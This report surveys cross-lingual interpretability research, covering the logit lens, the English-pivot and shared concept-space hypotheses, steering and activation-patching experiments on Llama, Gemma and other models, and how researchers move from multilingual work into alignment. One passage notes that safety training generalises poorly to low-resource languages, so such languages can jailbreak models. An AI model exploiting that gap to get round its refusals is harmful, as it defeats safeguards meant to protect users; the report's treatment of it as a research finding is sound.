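# Cross-lingual interpretability and the path from multilingual research to alignment

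## What cross-lingual interpretability studies, and two questions about it

Researchers in cross-lingual interpretability look inside language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model represents a concept in the same way in every language. Their tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Many of their questions come from research on language technology for languages other than English.

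In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. Each version asked for the opposite of "small" ("petit" in French, "小" in Chinese). The model completed all three correctly, but it could have done so with one mechanism for every language or with a separate mechanism for each, learned from text in that language. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes the alternatives as separate French and Chinese versions of Claude running side by side, or some core common to all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found very similar circuits behind the three prompts, with shared multilingual parts and a language-specific part in each.

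Whether that result holds generally has practical consequences. If a model uses the same machinery for every language, what it learns in one, good or bad, should carry over to the others. If the machinery is separate, developers have to train and check the model in each language separately. And if a model routes everything through English internally, English grammar, metaphors and attitudes may influence what it writes in Estonian.

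### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. The smallest version uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers, while the largest has 80 layers.

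Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to it. If h stands for the vectors entering a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the layer first computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then outputs h′ + MLP(h′). The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, researchers can study what each layer contributed.

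The French prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model has to predict the next word from the vector at that last position. Attention must therefore bring information to that position from earlier in the sentence, namely that the word was "petit" and that the request was for its opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row for every entry in its vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2), which gives a score for each possible next token.

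Looking for "smallness" in a single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP, often fails. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large models, partly because Lecomte and others have shown that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Some single neurons are still informative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another Meta model, and found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language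 of the prompt and tens that encode the concept.

Much of the recent work has moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that responds to one interpretable thing, such as smallness or French text, and it can span thousands of neurons. The dot product φ·h measures how strongly a feature φ is present in a residual-stream vector h, and adding a multiple of φ to h strengthens the feature. Both steps assume that concepts lie along straight lines, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that a direction that works may be only one of several structures a model uses to encode the concept.

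In an early large-scale study, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet, including some for particular cities and people that responded to the name in many languages and also to pictures. A feature active on the same content in several languages is a shared feature, and one active mainly on text in a single language is a language-specific feature. Whether a shared feature has the same effect in each language needs a separate test, because a feature could be active on both "small" and "petit" but influence the answer only in English.

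That test has to be an intervention, because reading a model's state can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Many methods only read the state, including the logit lens and probes. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to see which word that layer would predict. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as the language of the prompt, from the activations.

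Other methods change the model's internal state and record what happens to the output. Researchers switch a feature off (ablation), strengthen or add one (steering), or copy an internal state from one run of the model into another (activation patching). *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that changing a small set of features in the final layers changed the language in which the model answered. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, liken the two kinds of method to diagnosis and intervention. Barez and colleagues point out that showing that a change alters behaviour falls well short of identifying the mechanism, since other pathways may contribute to the same result.

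### Four answers to the technical question

A model that answers the French prompt with "grand" may be translating. On the English-pivot hypothesis, it turns "petit" into "small", finds the opposite in English and converts "large" back into French. The hypothesis has a precedent in prompting, where models often give better answers when told to translate a question into English first. Wendler and colleagues investigated whether models do the same unprompted. They noted that many researchers and journalists already assumed they did, and cited an Estonian news story as an example. Zhao and colleagues formalised a version of the hypothesis in 2024. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) summarises their version as converting the input to English for reasoning, integrating multilingual knowledge and then generating the output in the target language.

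Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama-2's middle layers work in a shared concept space, which lies nearer to English words than to others because 89.7% of the model's training text was English. This would explain why English words surface when one decodes those layers, without any step at which the model translates the sentence. Later papers tend to miss the difference between this view and a true English pivot. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, credits Wendler and colleagues with confirming that Llama-2 reasons in an English-based space. The two views are easy to confuse because both predict English words in the middle layers, so decoding those layers cannot by itself tell them apart. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) recounts a more general form of the concept-space view, in which whichever language dominates the training data shapes the common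 space. That language is usually but not always English. On this view, a model that learned mainly from Chinese text should lean towards Chinese.

A stronger claim is that the space is language-neutral, so that "small", "petit" and "小" lead to the same internal state and English has no special standing. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) credits Dumas and colleagues with causal evidence for language-agnostic concept spaces, obtained by patching concepts between languages. Lindsey and colleagues' findings partly support the claim. They judge that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses multilingual features, especially in its middle layers, but find that English remains the default output and that the shared features have more direct connections to English words.

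*Double Trouble* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The study trained 40 models, the bilingual ones on English plus one of eight other languages, and compared where they placed English concepts such as "wedding dress". Across 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from matched English-only models more than the English-only models differed from one another. This is consistent with a shared space, since wholly separate machinery for each language would presumably have left the English concepts mostly unchanged. But it is hard to reconcile with a space that is the same regardless of the training languages.

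The remaining possibility is that a model keeps largely separate machinery for each language. The support for this comes mostly from work on neurons. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* cites findings that language-specific neurons form distinct clusters with little sharing between languages. But the separation is not complete. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* reviews results in which about a quarter of the neurons active on a Japanese task were also active on Chinese ones, and deactivating one language's neurons hurt performance in the other. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese and report evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have.

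More than one of the four answers can be true of a single model at different depths. *When Meanings Meet* attributes to several groups a three-stage account in which a model maps the input language into a shared concept space, processes the concepts there, and maps the result to the output language. The neuron study of Llama 3.1 roughly fits this account, with language neurons most numerous in the final layers and concept neurons in the early and middle ones. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites patching experiments in which researchers could change the language and the conceptual content independently. The answer may also depend on the stage of training. According to the hypothesis in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), a model starts with separate encodings for "house", "casa" and "Haus" and merges them later, which takes less space. The most important open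 questions are how strongly the middle layers are biased toward English and whether that bias has any causal effect.

### Two research communities and a career question

Researchers in both multilingual language research and alignment have reasons to care about the result. Multilingual language research is part of natural language processing, the older field of getting computers to handle human language. Its researchers build and test systems for many languages, or for languages other than English, and spend much of their effort transferring abilities from languages with plenty of text to languages with little. Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, and to notice when they don't. Their core methods, as this report uses the term, are interpretability, auditing models for hidden behaviour, overseeing models, and studying how training generalises.

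The motives differ even where the experiments look alike. Wendler and colleagues end their paper hoping for less English bias and more equitable AI, while Anthropic presents its work as progress towards understanding AI systems and making sure they are reliable. The groups do have contact, though. For example, Wendler and colleagues thank one interpretability researcher for sharing her logit-lens code and another for advice on mechanistic interpretability.

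In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, works less well in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training models). *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) cites their paper, *Low-resource languages jailbreak GPT-4*. The result mattered to multilingual researchers as another case of speakers of smaller languages getting a worse service, and to alignment researchers as a case of training that fails to generalise. Whether a model uses shared or separate machinery for different languages bears directly on why it fails. By 2025 there was enough research on the problem for Yong and other co-authors to publish a survey, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still finds that English dominates the benchmarks, the alignment methods and the studies of attacks.

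This leads to the second question of whether researchers who start with multilingual problems use cross-lingual interpretability to move into alignment. A researcher counts as having moved if they do three things in order. They first publish on language technology for several languages or for languages other than English. They then publish a paper that examines a model's internals to compare how it handles different languages. Finally, they do alignment work in which language is no longer the subject, such as auditing models for concealed goals. This definition excludes someone who writes a paper on the English pivot and returns to machine translation. It also excludes someone who goes on to study jailbreaks in Swahili or Zulu, which is valuable for safety but still about language.

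The same papers may instead come from people already in interpretability who picked up languages as a test case. Languages are a good test case because a translated prompt keeps the meaning and changes nearly every token, so it separates features that respond to meaning from features that respond to particular strings. Lindsey and colleagues use languages this way, as one case study alongside others such as rhyming poems, two-digit addition and medical diagnosis. A cross-lingual paper is therefore weak evidence of which field its authors came from, and one has to check what they published before it and what they did next.

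Even a career that passes this check can be misleading evidence. Barez and colleagues describe how scattered communities, including natural language processing, converged under the name of mechanistic interpretability. A multilingual researcher who ends up in alignment may have gone where much of the discipline was going, whether or not they had written a cross-lingual paper. The evidence on careers consists mostly of individual cases, which can show that the route exists but give little idea of how many people take it or whether the cross-lingual paper made the difference.

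## Decoding the middle layers: do models pass through English?

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens dates from a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist. It works because a transformer's vectors keep the same length from the first layer to the last, so the final output step also accepts a vector from layer 20 or layer 50. If h is the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt after some middle layer, and U is the model's output matrix, the lens computes

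p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Normalisation rescales h to the scale the output matrix U was trained on. Multiplying by U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is high when h points in a similar direction to that token's row of U. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^z.

Because the lens exponentiates scores to get probabilities, a modest lead for English in the scores can become a large lead in probability. Suppose a middle-layer vector scores 12 for "flower" and 10 for "花". The lens then gives "flower" about 7.4 (e²) times the probability of "花", although the vector points strongly towards both.

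A lens reading shows which next token the model would favour if it stopped computing at that layer, not whether later layers use the decoded word. The lens always outputs a distribution over the vocabulary, so even a state that corresponds to no word in any language is decoded as words. Any part of the state that is nearly at right angles to the token rows of the output matrix barely affects the scores, though later layers may depend on it. Early layers pose a further problem because training never prepares their states for the final output matrix. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

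The tuned lens, a repaired version of the logit lens, adds a small trained map at each layer so that the middle-layer state predicts the final layer's output. Wendler and colleagues decided against using it because, if a model did pass through English on the way to a Chinese answer, the map would learn to turn the English state into the Chinese answer and hide the effect they were looking for.

### From "fleur" to "花"

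Wendler and colleagues applied the plain lens to all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They needed prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to only one language, which rules out tokens like "an" that occur in English, French and German. So they found 139 Chinese words in Llama-2's vocabulary that take a single token and have a single-token English translation. They translated these into German, French and Russian and dropped any word that began with the same token as its English version, which left 104, 56 and 115 words respectively.

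The researchers put the words into three kinds of prompt. A translation prompt shows four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one. A repetition prompt has the same layout but pairs each word with itself. A cloze prompt gives a sentence with a missing word, which the model has to supply in the language of the prompt. For example, one sentence describes something people give as a present and find in gardens, and the answer is the word for "flower". GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and the researchers had them translated.

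For each layer, they used the lens to read off the probabilities of the correct Chinese token and its English equivalent. These need not add up to one, because other tokens also get some probability. When a word could begin with several different tokens, they added up the probabilities of those tokens, so "f", "fl" and "flow" all count towards "flower".

In the worked example, the prompt lists the French words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain with their Chinese translations. It ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. The last layer of the 7-billion-parameter model correctly ranks "花" first, but the lens decodes "flower" from the layers before it. The prompt contains no English, so the English word must come from the model.

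The largest model shows the same sequence in results averaged over 353 prompts for translation into Chinese. In layers 1 to 40, neither language stands out, and the distribution has an entropy (a measure of how widely the probability is spread) of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, entropy falls to one or two bits and the English word dominates. The Chinese word becomes dominant in layers 71 to 80. The smaller models follow the same pattern on the translation and cloze tasks, as does Mistral-7B, from a different developer.

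Repetition prompts showed a weaker effect. In principle the model only has to copy a word it has just seen, yet for German, French and Russian the probability of the English word still rose first. For Chinese the two rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation explains part of the difference. All the Chinese words had their own token, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, so the detour through English may be smaller when the target word is a single token. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, but on the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. On the translation task Estonian went through the usual English phase.

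### Translation into English, or a concept that lies near it

Under the English-pivot hypothesis, a model translating "fleur" into Chinese first turns it into "flower", then turns "flower" into "花". The concept-space account is that "flower" appears when the middle layers are decoded only because the English word is closest to the model's state for the concept. The Chinese word would be further away because Chinese made up just 0.13% of Llama-2's training text.

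Wendler and colleagues support the concept-space account with a measurement that does not depend on which word the lens decodes. It captures how much of a state bears on predicting the next token at all, a quantity they call token energy. Write u_t for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token t, and v for the size of the vocabulary. Then

E(h)² = [(1/v) Σ_t cos²(h, u_t)] / [(1/v²) Σ_s Σ_t cos²(u_s, u_t)]

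The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and every token row, and the denominator is the same average among the token rows. A value of 1 would mean that the state is as close to the tokens as a typical token is. In the largest model, E stays around 20% until layer 70, a range that includes the whole English phase, then rises to 30% as the Chinese word replaces the English one. Most of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that matter little for the immediate prediction. The authors think these directions hold context, the target language and other information about the concept. They conclude that English may still count as a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

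The token-energy result shows that the middle state contains more than the English word "flower". But a model that translated into English would also have to store the rest of the prompt's content and the fact that the answer should be in Chinese, which would also lower token energy. Even in the last ten layers, where the model is clearly settling on a Chinese token, token energy reaches only 30%. The measure is good evidence against the simplest view, that the state at layer 50 is just an English word waiting to be translated, but it leaves open whether the model uses the English component to produce its answer.

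The lens cannot settle this either, since both accounts predict the same top token, and the question passed to the patching experiments that followed.

### Whole sentences instead of single words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) made the best-known challenge to the concept-space account in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They argued that tasks with one correct token differ from ordinary writing, which allows many continuations and mixes grammatical words with nouns and verbs. They tested four open models in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, with English as the baseline. The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B, the last of which was trained on 23 languages.

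Their prompts came from a dataset with ten open-ended prompts for each of 72 target words, and every model wrote 720 sentences. For each word a model produced, the researchers collected the English words that the logit lens decoded from the middle layers. GPT-4o then picked the closest match and graded it from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a word as chosen in English if its match was graded 4 (close synonym) or 5 (exact translation). They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

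One French prompt began with a boat sailing smoothly, and Llama continued it by describing water, a calm lake and the sun. "Water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not. With a Dutch prompt about people growing their own food, the English word "growing" appeared in the middle layers several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken". The researchers take this as a hint that the model plans words ahead in English.

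Across all the sentences, nouns and verbs often had an English counterpart in the middle layers, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya. The overall rate varied between models. For Mandarin output, 71% of words had an English counterpart in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya.

These figures are not comparable to the probabilities in the Llama-2 study, because a word counts if its English equivalent appears anywhere among the decoded tokens, even if it never dominates a layer. The grading was also fairly lenient. In one example the authors gave GPT-4o as a guide, the English word "how" scores a 4 as a match for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, cannot be classified, and the authors mark their share separately in their charts.

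Among the four models, those trained on more languages lean on English less. By Schut and colleagues' count, Gemma was trained on one language, Mixtral on five, Llama on eight and Aya on 23. They point out that the number of languages cannot fully explain the pattern, because French and German are well represented in the training of both Mixtral and Llama, yet the two models still differ. They suggest that smaller models may lean on English more because they have less room for separate representations. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and leans on English least. Four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

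Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal states. To make a model write about love, for example, one can subtract its average state on sentences about hate from its average state on sentences about love, and add a multiple of the difference while the model is writing. They built such topic vectors from sentences in each language, and used a second vector to push the model to write in the desired language. An attempt succeeded if the output contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering. Topic vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those built from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were truly universal, the language used to build the vectors should make no difference.

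This is evidence against a language-neutral space, but weaker evidence against the concept space proposed by Wendler and colleagues, which already leans towards English. The topic vectors from different languages were also similar, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8, so most of each vector's direction did not depend on its source language. Vectors from English may simply be cleaner. English words in the dataset average 1.39 tokens in Llama, against 2.12 for German, and a concept spread over several tokens may be harder to capture in one vector. Schut and colleagues also note that Wu and others found English steering vectors only comparable to, or slightly better than, those from the target language.

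Researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind offer two ways to reconcile their results with the earlier ones. A model may encode a concept in several forms but use only some of them when it writes. The single-word tests would then detect the forms it encodes, while the steering tests would detect the ones it uses. Alternatively, the tasks themselves may bring out different behaviour. Under either explanation, "models think in English" is too broad, since the English bias was clear for words that carry meaning but largely absent for grammatical ones.

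Schut and colleagues also looked for vulgar words among the decoded tokens and found the highest rates in Llama-3.1-70B, with 18.4% for Dutch and 6.3% for English. Meta had safety-tuned the model in eight languages, including English, French and German but not Dutch, and they suggest this might explain the gap. Their other figures don't support this very well, because Mandarin was not among the eight either, and its rate was 7.2%, below the 11.3% for French.

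### Newer models and models with less English

If the English phase comes from English-heavy training, changing the training mix should shrink it or shift it to another language. Zhong and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Schut and colleagues, found early support for this. They applied the lens to Swallow, a model further trained on Japanese, and to LLM-jp, trained from the start on Japanese and English. Both leaned towards Japanese in the middle layers.

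More recent tests mostly agree, though several are small parts of papers on other subjects. *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes a language model for Southeast Asia, repeated the Chinese cloze test on two 7-billion-parameter models at successive points in their training. In both models, English dominated around layer 24 and Chinese took over in the deeper layers. English probabilities were generally lower in the model whose training was more multilingual, especially in layers 30 and 31. The English phase was present throughout the training checkpoints.

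*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. On the English version of the science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the adapted models. The comparison is crude because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the researchers could only sort tokens into English and non-English. English questions would also push any model towards English, so the informative result is that Qwen-3 shifted earlier.

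In a larger comparison, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) first repeated the single-word tests on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, which it ranks in that order from least to most multilingual. It excluded English as a source or target language but still tracked the English word's probability. In Llama-2 the English word stayed a strong competitor across the layers. It was weaker in Aya and weaker still in Apertus, where the target language's probability rose earlier. The sequence in the Llama-2 study therefore holds for models trained overwhelmingly on English. The shared middle layers may not depend on English, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found them in a small model trained without it.

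English tokens in the middle layers may also have little to do with the word the model is about to write. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured the total lens probability of English function words such as "the" in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, as it translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to a peak of 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. They interpret the rise as a default towards English that the model later overrides. In their patching experiments, this default appeared one layer before the content of the sentence became available. Tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also describes English as a default output.

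Such a default would explain why English tokens appear, but not why the lens decodes "flower" specifically when the answer is "花". The source sentences in the Nynorsk test were also in English, so some of the English probability may come from the prompt. Still, the possibility of such a default means that a high share of English tokens is poor evidence of translation unless the tokens match the meaning of the coming word, as Wendler and colleagues required.

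### Different probes, different languages

All these results depend on the output matrix. Bayazit and colleagues found that other ways of reading the same states gave different answers. They compared the plain logit lens with the tuned lens and a third method that does not use the vocabulary. For this third method, they collected middle-layer states from text in each candidate language and fitted a Gaussian mixture model at every layer, with one bell-shaped cluster per language. Each new state then gets a probability of belonging to each language's cluster.

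The comparison used 882 exam-style questions in ten non-English languages. For the two lenses, a language-identification program classified short continuations generated from middle-layer states. The plain lens assigned much more probability to English than the cluster method did, particularly between half and three-quarters of the way through the network. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still decoded a good deal of English from states that the cluster method already grouped with the question's language. For Apertus, the methods gave more similar results, and both found little English.

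The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but Bayazit and colleagues suspect that it partly pulls the states towards the final answer, which was the earlier reason for avoiding it. Because they fitted the cluster method to text in each language, it may pick up script or tokenisation rather than language itself. It will classify a state that retains traces of a Turkish question as Turkish, whatever the model is doing with the question. They address this only in part, by showing that the results hardly change between subjects such as science and the humanities.

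The two methods give very different pictures of OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English. The cluster method puts its states in clearly separate regions for each language through nearly every layer, as if each language had its own machinery. Decoding the same states shows a persistent lean towards English, which suggests a pivot. The methods rarely agreed on the dominant language at any point in the training of OLMo-2 or Apertus, the two model families with public checkpoints. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made little difference, even though its data is often mostly English.

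The study covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the disagreement may look different in larger systems. It also omits very low-resource languages. It cannot establish which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly and Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions to test which of the readings matters to the output.

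## Swapping internal states between languages

The dispute over probes is about how to interpret a middle-layer state. Activation patching avoids this question by copying the state into another run. If a state from a German prompt still works when copied into the middle layers of a run on a French prompt, the later layers can use it there, whatever word a lens would decode from it.

### Two runs and one copied vector

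In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) designed a multilingual version of the experiment, which later studies have adapted. Dumas's four co-authors had already applied the logit lens to Llama-2 together. The team gave Llama-2-7B two prompts. The source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt begins with five worked examples and stops at the opening quotation mark of the answer.

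The researchers first run the model on the source prompt and save the residual-stream vector at the last token after every layer. They then run it on the target prompt, but after some layer j they overwrite the last-token vector with the saved one:

h⁽ʲ⁾(target) ← h⁽ʲ⁾(source)

The remaining layers run from the altered state, and the researchers compare the resulting next-word probabilities with those from an untouched run. Repeating this for each layer shows how the effect changes with depth.

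Both ends of such a curve are predictable. Copying the last-token vector after the final layer replaces the answer, because the output step uses only that vector. Copying it in the first few layers usually has no effect, because later layers still take information from the earlier tokens, which belong to the target prompt. The layers in between are more interesting, because there a copied state begins to change one property of the answer but not yet another.

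A change in the output does not by itself show what the copied vector contained. Overwriting a state with almost anything may disturb the model, and a state from another prompt carries the format of the task as well as a particular word. Researchers therefore repeat the patch with different copied-in states, called donors. A state from an unrelated prompt of the same type has the format but the wrong content, and an average over many prompts keeps only what they have in common. Patching in random numbers with the same mean and spread shows how much disturbance alone changes the output. A state from the same model and language gives a ceiling, since transfer between languages should not be expected to do better.

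Null results also need careful interpretation. If copying the last-token state has no effect, the information may be stored at another token, or later layers may recompute it.

### The word and the language change separately

Dumas and colleagues copied internal states from a German-to-Italian prompt for "book" into a French-to-Chinese prompt for "lemon". They tracked the Chinese and Italian words for both as possible answers, averaging over 200 pairs of prompts. When they copied the state at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "柠檬", Chinese for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16 it answered "limone", Italian for "lemon". From about layer 16 it answered "libro", Italian for "book".

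"Limone" appears in neither prompt, so the model must take the output language from the copied state and the concept from the prompt it was already processing. This implies that the last token encodes Italian as the output language by layer 12 but does not receive the concept until a few layers later.

Two accounts fit this result. Under the first, the model represents the concept and the language independently, so it needs one way of finding a word for "book" in each output language. Under the second, the model always represents the concept together with a language, as something like "German book", and needs a separate translation routine for every pair of languages.

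To tell the two accounts apart, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, overwriting its state at layer j and every later layer because the prompt's final token draws on the concept over several layers. With a single source prompt, this produced the Chinese word for "book", the combination missing from the first experiment, as both accounts predict. It worked for starting layers 0 to 15, after which the prompt's final token no longer takes information from that position.

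They then replaced the single source state with an average. Five prompts asked for the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. If a state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, the average over k prompts is

z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

so the concept survives and only the language parts blur. If the two are inseparable, the average is a muddle of five different things, and translation should suffer. In fact, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the gain came from mixing languages and not merely from having more examples. The researchers compare it to a majority vote, in which the peculiarities of each language cancel out.

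They found the same improvement in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B. They also tested more than single words by inserting the averaged state into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition. Llama-2-7B then wrote definitions about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when asked directly, or closer.

These results are strong evidence against wholly separate machinery for each language, but weaker evidence about whether the shared concept leans towards English. If the model converted the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words into much the same English-like state, the average of the five states would also be English-like and would translate just as well. The experiment shows that later layers can use a state with no single source language, which is possible whether the shared space is neutral or leans towards English. The vocabulary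 was also simple. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), and they accept that language and concept may be entangled in subtler ways.

### English, then content, then the target language

Dumas and colleagues copied states between prompts that the model could handle. Qian and Scherrer copied states from successful runs into failing ones to find out which part of a successful run corrects the failure, and at what depth.

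They used sentences that exist in many languages, so the content stays fixed while the language varies. For each translation contrast, they picked sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, according to an automatic quality score. In seven of the 22 translation contrasts, the two directions share a target language, as with Hindi to English (good) and Kashmiri to English (bad), so a patch can improve only the content. In nine, the directions share a source but not a target, which isolates the choice of language. In the other six, both differ. Nine more contrasts use multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another.

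Each patch changes very little. It replaces one vector of 2,560 numbers, at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and only while the model computes the first token of its answer. Everything after that runs normally. The researchers compared four donors:

- the *matched* donor, the state from the successful run on the same sentence;
- the *shuffled* donor, the state from a successful run on a different sentence;
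- the *mean* donor, the average of all the successful states;
- the *mean difference*, the average successful state minus the average failing one, which they added to the failing state instead of overwriting it.

The first effect was a switch into English. In the six contrasts where the good direction led into English and the bad one into another language, patching did almost nothing before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, all four donors took effect together. The gain in chrF++, which scores the overlap of character sequences with a reference translation, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points for the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 for the shuffled one. The other two donors did as well or slightly better. Since a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, the patch at layer 16 supplied a general signal to write English. Depending on the contrast, 68% to 94%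 of the outputs were in English.

Qian and Scherrer call this signal a default. The patching results alone don't establish that, because every donor in these six contrasts came from a prompt that asked for English. Their Nynorsk lens readings are also necessary evidence, because English words rose there even though the prompt asked for another language.

Content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. Where both directions shared a target language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points at that layer and the shuffled donor, which came from a different sentence, worsened it by 2.35. The gap between them was 4.14 points, up from 0.43 at layer 16. The gains are small because the output was already in the right language, but the shuffled donor should do harm only if the state has begun to carry the sentence's content.

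The reading questions show the same step much more sharply. Without a patch, the model scored 0.10, compared with 0.87 on the same questions in its stronger language. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. The shuffled and mean donors levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about chance for four options. The share of patched answers that agreed with the successful run's answer, right or wrong, rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

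This is strong evidence that the answer is available at that position from layer 17, but weaker evidence that the two languages share a representation of the passage. The answers are letters, A to D, which are the same in every language, so a state that contained only "the answer is B" would produce the same jump.

The specific non-English target language emerged last. Most switches to a particular non-English language began at layers 22 to 24, and they were far less complete. Patching turned 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese and 42% into Hindi, but only 12% of Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs into Russian. For the closest languages, the evidence that the language is chosen at layer 24 therefore comes mainly from the lens, which distinguished Nynorsk from Swedish spelling and Ukrainian from Russian only from that layer onward.

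The order held when Qian and Scherrer repeated the work on two other models, though the depths differed.

| Model | Layers in model | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the first two stages overlap. The English switch builds up over layers 10 to 13, and the matched donor already has a small but significant advantage at layer 13.

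### Does language come before or after content?

Dumas and colleagues found that the output language is encoded before the concept, whereas Qian and Scherrer place the specific target language after the content. The languages they tested may account for most of the difference. Dumas and colleagues switched the output into Italian, which would belong in Qian and Scherrer's early cluster of English and other high-resource languages in Latin script. The late switches involve Chinese, Hindi, Russian, or closely related pairs such as Swedish and Nynorsk. A model may select "English or something like it" early and any other language late.

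*Separating Syntax from Language*, a third study, supports the view that language is set before concept, and adds an earlier step for word order. Its base prompt is for translating "I saw the green car" into French, where the noun comes first ("voiture verte"). The other prompt is for translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first ("rode stoel"). Both stop just before the noun phrase. Without patching, Llama-3-8B continues the base prompt with "voiture". Patching in the Dutch prompt's internal state from layer 14 gives "verte", which is still French but follows Dutch word order. Patching from layer 17 gives "groene", Dutch for "green", and patching from layer 19 gives "rode", the answer to the Dutch prompt.

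Word order switched before language, and language before concept, in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three sentence types. In the ninth, word order and language switched at the same layer. The separate word-order effect was modest, and it was negligible in mGPT, the only model in the study known to have balanced multilingual training.

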